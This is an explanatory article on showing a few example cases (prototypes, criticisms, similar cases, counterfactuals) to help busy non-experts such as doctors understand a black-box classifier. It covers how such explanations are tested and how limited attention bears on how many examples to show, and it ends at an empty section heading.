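# Explaining a black-box model with a few examples to people with limited attention

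## Showing cases instead of describing the model

An example-based explanation of a predictive model consists of real or constructed cases and the model's output for each. A hospital that uses software to select patients for further tests might show its doctors a few patients the software selected and a few it did not, without explaining the mathematics. The approach belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), research that tries to make complex models understandable to people. It also has older roots in the psychology of categories and in expert systems that store past cases. Part of its appeal is that people can read a patient record without training in statistics. It is less clear whether they can learn anything reliable about the model from a few records, and this depends heavily on which records they see and how many.

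### The model and the person who acts on it

These models are mostly classifiers, which are functions that take the recorded features of a case and return one of a fixed set of labels. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write this as b(x) = ŷ, where b is the classifier, x is the list of features (age, blood values, weight) and ŷ is the label. A learning algorithm produces b from a training set, which contains past cases with their recorded true labels. The predicted label ŷ may differ from the true outcome y. For example, the classifier may label a healthy patient "ill".

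A black-box model is a predictive model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal computation they cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says this can be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because it is proprietary. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether an offender will reoffend and whose maker kept its workings secret. They also describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background. A single photograph of a husky in snow that the classifier labelled "wolf" would help an observer find that fault, whereas ten correctly labelled photographs of wolves in snow would not.

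The people who need such an explanation often did not build the model. A clinician may use a model's output to decide whether to order a biopsy, a loan officer to decide whether to lend, and a fraud analyst to decide whether to block a card. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) call these people non-technical end-users in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations, and complain that research has mostly served developers. A developer who finds a fault can retrain the model, while a clinician can only follow or overrule its output for each patient.

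How much explanation people need also depends on how much time they have. Guidotti and colleagues point out that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while someone processing a loan may prefer a fuller one. In the work they reviewed in 2018, they found no real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. Every decision-maker has an attention budget, the most examples or detail they can or will examine, and in a busy clinic it is small.

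### Four kinds of example

Suppose a model flags a 58-year-old woman as probably ill. Her reading on a blood marker is 62, and she recently lost 4 kg. Her doctor could see any of four kinds of example alongside the flag.

| Case | Age | Blood marker | Weight lost | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient herself | 58 | 62 | 4 kg | flagged |
| Prototype | 66 | 71 | 5 kg | flagged |
| Criticism | 31 | 22 | 11 kg | flagged |
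| Similar case | 57 | 60 | 4 kg | flagged |
| Counterfactual example | 58 | 48 | 4 kg | not flagged |

A prototype is a case chosen because it is typical of a class or group of cases. The 66-year-old represents most of the patients the model flags, who are elderly and have a high marker and some weight loss. A criticism is a case chosen because the prototypes represent it badly. The 31-year-old has a low marker and has lost a lot of weight, and nobody who had seen only the prototype would expect the model to flag her. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex body of data and that people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Guidotti and colleagues similarly remark that the exceptions to an explanation can be more informative than the explanation itself, but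 that analysts seldom examine them.

A similar case (technically, a nearest neighbour) is a past case that is close to the new one by some measure of distance. The 57-year-old differs from the patient by one year and two points on the marker. Her record may also include what happened next, which no model output contains. If her biopsy found nothing, her case is evidence about how far to trust the model as well as how it behaves.

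A counterfactual example is a changed version of a case, usually changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different output. In symbols, the closest one is the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) such that b(x′) ≠ b(x). For this patient, a marker of 48 instead of 62 would have removed the flag. This describes how the model behaves, but a drug that lowered her marker might leave the illness unchanged.

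Researchers define "typical" in different ways. Jin and colleagues define a typical example as the case for which the model gives the target label the highest probability. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes prototypes as representative cases from a dense region of the data. A case can meet the first definition but not the second. For example, a patient with a marker of 300 might get the model's most confident flag but resemble hardly any other patient. The second definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, and a doctor who hears that a case is typical will probably assume that it is representative.

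The kinds of example also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, and a local explanation covers one prediction. Similar cases and counterfactual examples are local, because both start from a particular patient. Prototypes and criticisms usually serve as global explanations, for instance when a head of department is deciding whether to adopt the software. However, Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model. A doctor shown a typical ill patient therefore learns about the illness, and would need to see a typical flagged patient to learn about the model.

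The cases shown can be real or constructed. Poché and colleagues restrict their survey to real cases from the training set, arguing that these are plausible by definition and don't require trusting a second model to generate them. Constructed cases can be implausible, like the counterfactual 10-year-old with a PhD that Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) describe in *Overlooked and Underutilized*. The nearest real person who received the other output can be shown instead, but that person will usually differ from the patient in several features, which makes it harder to see which ones mattered.

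Real cases also pose a privacy risk, because each one is somebody's record. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) warn that showing data points as explanations can breach privacy, and they report attacks that used explanations to reconstruct a complete training set (*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). This is a serious argument for hospitals to use constructed cases, despite their other defects.

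Examples show people how a model behaves on a few cases and leave them to generalise from those cases. The alternatives are feature scores, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and rules, which state a condition ("marker above 50 and age above 40") under which the model gives a label. Both already provide a generalisation.

### Ten thousand patients

How well people can generalise from a few cases depends on how common the interesting cases are. Suppose the model screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the illness. It flags 80 of the ill patients and 495 of the healthy ones.

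| | Ill | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate of an outcome, usually called prevalence in medicine, is the share of all cases that have it. The base rate of the illness is 1%, so there are 99 healthy patients for every ill one. This is a severe class imbalance, which means a large difference in frequency between the outcomes that a model distinguishes. The imbalance makes some familiar measures of quality, such as the share of correct labels, nearly useless. The model labels 9,485 of the 10,000 patients correctly, or about 95%, while a model that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99% of them and find no illness.

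In this table, the illness and the model's positive output are both rare, and they are easy to confuse with each other. The illness affects 1% of patients, while the model flags 5.75%, nearly six times as many, because many of its flags are false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 flagged patients are ill, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that have the outcome) is about 14%.

How rare the relevant cases are depends on what the doctor wants to know. To learn when the model flags someone, she has to see flagged patients, healthy or not. To learn when its flags are right and whom it misses, she has to see ill patients, including the 20 in 10,000 whom the model misses. A random draw of ten patients would include at least one flagged patient roughly 45% of the time, at least one ill patient roughly 10% of the time, and at least one missed patient about 2% of the time.

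Random draws are therefore a poor way to choose cases for someone with limited attention, which is one reason researchers have built algorithms to select them. The doctor sees different cases depending on which group the algorithm selects from. Most flagged patients are healthy, so a prototype of the flagged group may well be a healthy person whom the model flagged by mistake. A prototype of the ill group comes from a different and much smaller set of people. If a case is labelled only "typical positive case", the doctor cannot tell which group it represents.

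### Why cases might suit people

The belief that people reason well from cases comes in good part from research on categories in the 1970s. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) explored the idea that members of a category are linked by overlapping features, as relatives are, and that people regard the members with the most overlap as the most typical. The traditional view was that a category has a definition, a set of features that every member shares. Rosch and Mervis took six everyday categories of 20 items each (furniture ran from chair to telephone) and had 400 students list the items' attributes. Each attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's total was the sum of its attributes' scores.

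Four of the six categories had only one attribute common to all 20 items, and the other two had none. But the totals correlated strongly with typicality ratings that Rosch had collected earlier. Further experiments used artificial categories of letter strings, which let the experimenters control how much the items overlapped. Participants learned strings more easily and identified them faster when the strings shared more with their own category and less with the other categories.

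In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch connected such findings to economy, the idea that a system of categories should provide the most information for the least cognitive effort. This idea attracted people who design explanations. Somebody who knows one ordinary kitchen chair knows most of what there is to know about kitchen chairs, and a doctor with two minutes to spare would like to understand a model with as little effort.

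Computer science developed its own way of using cases, called case-based reasoning. Aha's *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application* describes it as a way of designing expert systems that store past cases and return to them when a query comes in. Poché and colleagues list the four steps of its usual cycle: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution to fit, and retain the result for the future. For the 58-year-old patient, such a system would retrieve the case of the 57-year-old woman, reuse her treatment plan, revise it where the two women differ, and store the outcome. An explanation of a black-box model generally uses only the retrieval step, so the doctor gets the similar case and has to work out for herself what follows from it.

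Karolczak and Stefanowski build most on this history. They call prototypes "the cognitive path of least resistance" and compare them to illness scripts, the mental pictures of typical disease that guide clinical reasoning. But theirs is a position paper, and the claim that examples help people understand a model still needs testing. Rosch was more careful. She separated the finding that people can rate typicality from claims about the role of prototypes in mental processing and learning, for which she saw little evidence. *Prototype Abstraction in Category Learning?* (Palmeri and Flanery, 2001) asks whether people learn categories by abstracting prototypes, forming simple rules or remembering particular exemplars. The limited consensus they saw favoured a mixture of rules and remembered exemplars. If that is right, a doctor may learn more from several particular patients than from the single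 most typical one.

The psychology also concerns categories that people made for their own use, whereas a learning algorithm determines which patients a model flags, and those patients may not resemble one another in a way a person can see. Poché and colleagues imagine a person who sees two red, round objects and assumes that the colour matters, when the model is using the shape. Background knowledge may help, but *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cautions that prototype methods often assume subject knowledge that non-experts lack. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that examples are intuitive but cannot faithfully explain a decision when they differ too much from the case at hand.

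Poché and colleagues cite studies in which people generally found similar cases more convincing than other kinds of explanation. This is weaker support for showing cases than it sounds, because a doctor can find a case convincing and still misjudge what the model will do with the next patient. A stricter test is forward simulation, in which people study the examples and then predict the model's output on new cases.

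## What it means to understand a model, and how it is tested

Forward simulation measures only one of five things that studies call understanding. An explanation that improves one of them can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

| Measure | What the doctor does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Reads a new patient's record and predicts whether the model flags the patient | Her prediction matches the model's output |
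| Counterfactual simulation | Knows that the model flagged the 58-year-old, and predicts its output for a blood marker of 48 instead of 62 | Her prediction matches the output for the changed record |
| Error detection | Looks for patients whom the model has labelled wrongly | She finds the false alarms and the missed patients |
| Appropriate reliance | Decides on a biopsy with the model's output in front of her | She follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong |
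| Felt understanding | Rates how well she understands the model | None, since a rating has no right answer |

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the two simulation tasks in a 2017 review. In their version of counterfactual simulation, which *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses, people edit a case to change the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead gave people the changed case and asked them to predict the model's output, which is easier to do on a large scale.

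Both simulation tasks concern only the model. A doctor could predict every flag and still not know which ones are false alarms. To find those, she has to know something about the illness, and a good diagnostician may find them without understanding the model at all. Reliance also involves a decision with consequences. For example, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* examines people who pick mushrooms with an AI's help, where wrongly trusting the AI may be fatal. Decision theory goes further, defining an explanation's value as how much it improves the decisions.

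Some researchers doubt that prediction amounts to understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can replicate a process without understanding it. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separates "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. A doctor who predicts the model's flags correctly has enabledness but may lack comprehension, which she may not need until she sees an unusual patient.

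### Where the measures come apart

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured several of these abilities in the same people. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model, which adds up weighted features. Everybody saw the same apartments and predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

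The 1,250 participants in the first experiment practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high, so a participant who noticed the odd layout could correct for the error.

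People who saw the two-feature model with its weights visible were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though the model was more accurate than they were. Visible weights also made people less likely to correct the model's prices for the two apartments it overpriced. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layouts nearly removed this difference, which suggests that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartments. These participants saw weights rather than past cases, but reading six past cases also leaves a doctor less time for her patient.

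More recent work separates predicting a model's decisions from knowing the rule behind them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Colour marked the stretch of line that supposedly decided the class. Participants predicted the class of 20 graphs with feedback, then of 20 more without it. When the marking was fully correct, they matched the AI on 69% of the test graphs on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people scored high, while others stayed near chance. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct marking could name the real pattern, a local peak or dip in the line, and some of those who predicted accurately named a wrong one.

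### A forward-simulation test, step by step

A badly designed test can make a useless explanation look good, and Hase and Bansal designed theirs to prevent this. They tested 32 undergraduates on two models, one that classified film review excerpts as positive or negative and one that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation, including feature scores from a method called LIME and a prototype method that shows the learned prototype most similar to the input. The forward test had four phases.

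1. The participant studies 16 cases, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. Without looking back at those cases, the participant predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new ones.
3. The participant returns to the original 16 cases, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new cases again.

The effect of the explanation is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

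Keeping the explained cases separate from the test cases prevents the explanation from revealing the answer. LIME, for instance, displays the model's predicted probability along with the feature scores, so anyone who sees it for a test case can read off the output. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same cases for explanation and prediction.

The baseline in phase 2 measures how well people do using only what they already know and what they can work out from the bare cases. Without it, a score of 70% after the explanations might look like a success even if the participants would have scored 70% anyway.

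Balancing the test examples by whether the model was correct keeps people from scoring well by giving the true label instead of predicting the model's answer. The two models labelled about 81% of the reviews and 83% of the income records correctly, so someone who gave every review its true label would match the review model about four times in five without knowing anything about it. People are prone to answering this way because they tend to assume that an AI shares their own beliefs, which *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) calls belief projection. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that giving the true label would match the model only half the time.

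Participants also had to give an answer for every case. Some explanations are rules that apply to only a few cases. If participants could skip the rest, a very narrow rule would earn an excellent score, even though a doctor using it would still have to make decisions about the patients it doesn't cover.

With these precautions in place, most of the explanations showed no clear benefit. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, averaged over forward and counterfactual tests. Prototypes raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 18, but forward accuracy fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. Among ten comparisons of method and test type, one result as strong as the prototype gain could easily be chance. If the gain is real, it may be because people in the counterfactual test had the explanation beside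 the case they were judging. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 cases, and some complained that this was hard.

The baseline already includes an explanation by examples, because participants studied sixteen cases with the model's output on each. They then predicted about 70% of the outputs correctly in the forward test. Nobody tested them before they saw the cases, so it is unknown how much the cases helped. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) even defines people's performance after a brief study of input–output pairs as "unaided" comprehension. To measure what the cases themselves teach, researchers need to test participants before the first case or compare groups who see different cases.

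Researchers have since applied the approach to language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predict a model's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. They are explicitly told to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. This takes less effort than balancing as a guard against belief projection, but it depends on participants following the instruction.

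### When the model rarely flags anyone

In the screening example, a person who answers "not flagged" for every patient agrees with the model 94.25% of the time without knowing anything about it. The plain score, the share of predictions that match the model's output, is therefore almost worthless here as a measure of understanding.

Scoring the flagged and unflagged patients separately solves the problem. The sensitivity of a person's predictions is the share of patients flagged by the model for whom the person predicted a flag. Their specificity is the share of unflagged patients for whom the person predicted no flag. Doctors normally use these terms for how well a test detects an illness, and in that sense the screening model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Here, the terms describe how well a person predicts the model's output.

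If p is the share of patients the model flags, then

agreement = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity.

With p = 0.0575, specificity counts for more than sixteen times as much as sensitivity. The table compares four people.

| How the person answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement | Mean of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not flagged" | 0% | 100% | 94.25% | 50% |
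| Always "flagged" | 100% | 0% | 5.75% | 50% |
| "Flagged" for exactly the patients who are ill | 13.9% | 99.8% | 94.85% | 56.9% |
| Has partly learned the model's behaviour | 80% | 90% | 89.4% | 85% |

The person who has learned something agrees with the model less often than the one who never predicts a flag. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is enough alone, because a person can score perfectly on either by always giving the same answer. The two also measure different errors, since a doctor with low sensitivity fails to predict many of the flags the model raises, while one with low specificity predicts many flags it doesn't raise.

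The third person diagnoses every patient correctly but knows nothing about the model. She agrees with the model more often than the other three people do because it is usually right about healthy patients. In a test balanced the way Hase and Bansal balanced theirs, she would match the model on every patient it labelled correctly and on none of the others. She would therefore score 50%, the same as the two people who never change their answer.

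Balance also matters when a test is small. A random set of 32 patients would contain fewer than two flagged ones on average, so a doctor's sensitivity would depend on one or two answers. A balanced set of 32 has 16 flagged patients and 16 unflagged ones, with half of each group ill. That requires eight of the 20 ill patients whom the model missed, and a smaller hospital may not have eight. Because the model flags half the patients in a balanced test, a good score is no evidence that the doctor knows how rarely it flags patients in her clinic.

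Some researchers replace the human participants with a second model that learns to predict the first model's outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this and scores the predictions by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of predicted flags that are correct. F1 is zero for a predictor that never predicts a flag. However, a machine doesn't have a person's limited attention and can train on thousands of explained cases, so its success is weak evidence that a doctor would learn from six.

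### Satisfaction and trust

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal did both, asking participants to rate on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and a composite of several methods got the highest ratings, but the composite did not clearly improve prediction. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may have been uninformative or slightly informative.

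Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which fictional people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to get the largest total payout. After each of ten practice problems, all participants saw the best answer. One group got nothing more. Another also got a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information, such as that filing for benefits at 70 pays the most in the long run. The third group got an "actionable" explanation, such as that this person will live long and should therefore file late to get larger monthly payments.

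On ten further problems without help, the actionable group erred by an average of 2.52 years per choice, the placebic group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. The two groups given explanations were still equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. The evidence that actionable explanations were better than none was weaker, because the difference was statistically significant for the bonus money people earned but not for their error in years. The group without explanations had also seen ten solved cases, and its error fell from 3.23 years in practice to 2.87 in the test, so solved cases alone may have taught people something.

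In this study, people who said that the practice had prepared them well, or that the explanations had helped, tended to make smaller errors. But their ratings were more closely related to their own performance than to the kind of explanation they had received. Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. A satisfaction survey would therefore be least reliable for flawed explanations, which a hospital would most need to reject.

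Trust also depends on which cases people see. In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023) considered auditors with time for only a few examples. They showed 320 people a model's explanations for either ambiguous cases, where human raters disagreed about the correct label, or unambiguous ones, where the raters agreed. Unambiguous cases increased trust as long as the explanations were plausible. When the explanations were highly implausible, unambiguous cases made the implausibility easier to notice and reduced trust. The effects differed between images and tabular data.

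A likely reason is that people can check the explanation against a firm answer when the case is clear, but may excuse an odd explanation when the case is doubtful. If so, a vendor with plausible-sounding explanations could win a hospital's trust by demonstrating the software only on patients whose diagnosis was obvious. The hospital would learn little about how the software handles doubtful cases, where its doctors most need help. More trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it, which a trust score cannot show.

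### Samples and exemplars

Even a typical, correctly labelled case can teach somebody the wrong thing. The philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of exemplification helps to explain how. In her account, an example refers to some of its features and makes them stand out. A paint company's colour card exemplifies a shade of paint, but not the card's size or shape. To learn from an example, people have to recognise which of its features matter and which group of things shares them. Elgin calls help with this "stage setting", which can mean adding an arrow, presenting a contrasting case or choosing an instance in which the feature is easy to see.

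Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, applies the theory to image classifiers and distinguishes exemplars from samples. Elgin uses "exemplar" for anything that exemplifies. Mann reserves it for examples with enough stage setting to make misinterpretation unlikely and calls the rest samples, though the difference is one of degree. For somebody learning to recognise a species of bird, a photograph of an unusual specimen among other birds is a sample, while a field guide drawing that emphasises the distinguishing marks and omits the clutter is an exemplar.

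Current methods select prototypes and criticisms, which Mann classes as samples. She grants that it is relatively clear which group these samples represent, but people still have to guess which features matter, and the classifier may be responding to a watermark or background that they don't notice.

Suppose the screening model relies mainly on which laboratory analysed the blood, because one laboratory serves a specialist clinic where many patients are ill. The prototype is the same 66-year-old as before, now with a laboratory code at the bottom of the record. The doctor reads the age, the marker and the weight loss, and concludes that a high marker triggers the flag. The prototype is accurate, typical of flagged patients, and includes the laboratory code, but to her it is only a sample of those patients and doesn't explain why the model flags them. More prototypes would probably reinforce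 her mistake, because most patients from that laboratory also have high markers.

She would also do well in an ordinary forward-simulation test, since the marker and the laboratory usually go together. She would predict wrongly for a patient with a high marker whose blood went to another laboratory, so the test exposes her mistake only if it includes such patients. A counterfactual question that changed only the laboratory code would expose it directly.

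Highlighting the code would make the prototype more like an exemplar. So would adding a second record that differed only in the code and had no flag, which would be a counterfactual example. One participant in the study by Jin and colleagues wanted this kind of help, with the examples in a table and the important features highlighted. Its absence may also matter in practice. In one film-review item that Hase and Bansal discuss, the prototype method gave a similar review but picked out no important words, so people could not tell what the two reviews had in common. Only 7 of 13 answers to that item were correct after explanations of various kinds.

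But somebody has to know what to highlight. Mann considers the objection that making an exemplar requires the understanding it is supposed to provide. She replies that experts can first gain that understanding with suitable methods and then use exemplars to pass it on. With a black-box model, the highlighting will often come from feature scores, which can be wrong. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people whose coloured marking covered only 70% of the right stretch of line scored 54%, close to guessing. A highlight on the wrong field of a patient's record could do as much harm as no highlight, and the doctor would have no way of knowing it was wrong.

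Mann also suspects that artificial images will often make better exemplars than real ones, because their makers can leave out irrelevant details. Poché and colleagues, by contrast, prefer real cases. An invented record containing little besides the laboratory code would make the code hard to overlook, but it would not describe a real patient. Mann's argument is philosophical, with no experiment, so it is still unclear whether a doctor would learn more from the invented record or a real one.

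## Limited attention and the number of examples

A second record, identical to the 66-year-old's except for the laboratory code, could correct the doctor's mistake about the marker. A third might show her a patient whom the model flags for weight loss alone. At some point she stops reading, perhaps because she can't remember any more, has run out of time or doesn't want to make the effort.

Working memory, which holds information while people think about it, can hold only a few items, so a doctor who compares five records from memory will lose some of the details. Time is a limit even for somebody who forgets nothing, because ten records at 30 seconds each take five minutes. Attention also depends on effort, and a doctor with a free afternoon and every record in front of her may still skim the first one and accept the flag.

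A remedy for one limit on attention may do little for the others. Printing the records side by side gives the reader less to remember, but just as much to read. Leaving out irrelevant fields saves time, but it won't make a reader care about the answer if they didn't already.

### A fixed number of cases

The simplest way to represent limited attention is to cap the number of cases a person is shown, which suits a shortage of time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposes SP-LIME, which chooses the cases to show someone who will look at no more than B of them, where B is the budget. SP-LIME builds on LIME, which scores a case's features by testing the model on altered versions of that case and fitting a weighted sum to the outputs.

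SP-LIME first runs LIME on every case. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it, the method then adds up the absolute size of each feature's scores over all cases to get the feature's importance, I_j. Finally, it looks for the set V of at most B cases with the greatest coverage:

c(V) = the sum of I_j over every feature j that has a score in at least one case in V.

Checking every possible set would take too long, so SP-LIME picks one case at a time, always the one that adds the most coverage. As an invented example, suppose the blood marker has an importance of 10, age 6, weight loss 5 and the laboratory 3.

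| Case, in order of choice | Features with a score | Coverage added |
|---|---|---|
| 66-year-old | marker, age | 16 |
| 31-year-old | weight loss | 5 |
| Patient from the specialist clinic | marker, laboratory | 3 |
| 57-year-old | marker, age | 0 |

With two examples, the doctor doesn't learn that the laboratory matters, but with three she sees every feature affect a prediction. The example of the 57-year-old adds nothing, because the example of the 66-year-old already shows the same features.

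The gains in the last column shrink, and under this formula they can never grow, because a feature counts only the first time it appears. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that picking cases one by one, each time taking the one that adds the most coverage, reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. But counting a feature only once assumes that a doctor learns it from a single case. She may need several before she notices the feature or works out which values of it trigger the flag.

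When the number of cases is fixed, the choice of cases makes a difference. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two classifiers, one of which had learned from biased data. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 75% picked correctly after seeing randomly chosen cases, and more did so after seeing cases chosen by SP-LIME. SP-LIME saves people's attention but uses computer time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that a laptop took just under three seconds to produce one explanation of a model with 1,000 decision trees, so explanations for 10,000 patients could take about eight hours.

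The designer has to choose the budget B, because SP-LIME doesn't determine how large it should be. Each explanation is also limited to K features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, but in practice they kept it constant and left other values to future work.

### What an explanation is worth

A budget of six treats the sixth case as free and the seventh as impossible. Weighing one more case against the attention it takes requires a measure of what the case is worth. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure the value of an explanation by how much it could improve a decision. Their framework has a state s that the decision-maker doesn't know (whether the patient is ill), an action a (whether to do a biopsy), a utility u(a, s) for each combination, and a signal V, which is whatever information she receives.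 The best expected result she can get with the signal is

R_V = the average, over the values v that V can take, of max_a E[u(a, s) | v].

The value of the signal is R_V − R_∅, where R_∅ is the best expected result without any signal.

In one of their examples, a biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1, a biopsy that finds nothing is worth 0, and doing no biopsy is worth a constant between 0 and 1. If that constant is 0.1, an arbitrary choice, the 10,000 screened patients give these totals:

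| What the doctor knows | Whom she biopsies | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 1% of patients are ill | nobody | 1,000 |
| The model's flags | 575 flagged patients | 1,022.5 |
| The flags, and which of them are right | 80 patients | 1,072 |
| Who is ill | 100 patients | 1,090 |

Examples that let the doctor recognise every false alarm would add 49.5 units, or about 0.086 for each of the 575 flags. This is the most that examples shown beside a flag can add on average, unless they also help her find patients the model missed. If the effort of reading them outweighs this gain, she does better to skip them.

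*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons against counting how many decisions turn out right, though that would be simpler. A doctor can act sensibly on the evidence and still be unlucky, and some mistakes do much more harm than others.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation. She already has the patient's features and the model's output, and she knows exactly how they relate to the illness. The explanation is computed from those features and that output, so it gives her no new information. Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, such as someone who works from an imprecise version of the record because extracting the rest would take too much effort, or someone who has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action. Limited attention is a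 reason to show examples at all, as well as a reason to show only a few.

Unlike the ideal reasoner, a real doctor also hasn't learned the exact relation between records and illness, so she can learn something new from a similar patient whose biopsy found nothing.

### A price on information

Rational inattention, a theory developed by the economist Christopher Sims, puts a price on attention itself. A person decides how closely to look at the world, and chooses the signal that maximises

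expected utility − λ × I(S; V).

Here I(S; V) is the mutual information between the state and the signal, the average amount by which the signal reduces her uncertainty about the state. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each bit lowers her payoff by λ. Among formal accounts of attention, this one comes close to a limit on mental capacity, although it measures the information a person takes in rather than the number of items she can hold in memory.

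A flagged patient has a 14% chance of being ill, so the doctor has 0.58 bits of uncertainty. Under the utilities above, knowing for certain whether the patient is ill would gain her 0.086 units. She would therefore prefer complete certainty to no further information only if the effort of learning each bit lowered her utility by less than about 0.15 units. Usually her best choice is in between, to look just closely enough to improve her odds. If the effort per bit is great enough, it is rational to ignore the examples.

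In the formula, the attention required depends only on the amount of information acquired about the state. Forty irrelevant fields in a record contain no information about the illness, so they add nothing to the attention required, even though the doctor has to read past them. Rational inattention is therefore a better model of someone who already knows where to look than of someone who is searching.

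### Effort as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used costs and benefits to explain a common failure called overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In their account, people choose between relying on the AI, which takes almost no effort, and engaging with the task by solving it themselves or checking the AI's answer. They state this in words. A simple version in symbols is that a person checks when

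b × (q_check − q_AI) > e,

where b is the reward for a right answer, q_AI is the AI's chance of being right, q_check is the person's chance of being right after checking, and e is the effort of checking, in the same units as the reward. An explanation can tip the balance by making checking easier or more accurate.

The team tested the account in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

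On mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the drawn path made no clear difference to overreliance. On 50 × 50 mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, it reduced overreliance. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than a drawn one, and in a further analysis it was no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors even easier to see. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer.

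In an experiment with 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze also produced less overreliance than a bonus of one cent. If checking always gave the right answer, it would be worth 10 cents with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one, according to the formula above.

The last experiment tested how effort affects the value people place on an explanation. Each of 76 people could earn 100 credits by doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 by doing it with an explanation as well. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for it fell to 25 credits. If they refused it, the offer rose to 75. Further choices narrowed the range, and the number of credits a person would give up for the explanation measured its value to them. People gave up about 17 more credits for it on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

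These results support the idea that people spend effort on an explanation when it saves them more effort elsewhere. The size of the effects may not carry over to patient records, because a similar patient who turned out to be healthy proves nothing about the current patient, whereas a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that explanations by contrasting examples may give only a rough idea of how an AI behaves, without showing whether its answer is right. Still, a doctor who can make the diagnosis at a glance has little reason to read past cases, so examples are most likely to help when the diagnosis is hard.

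### The argument for a best number

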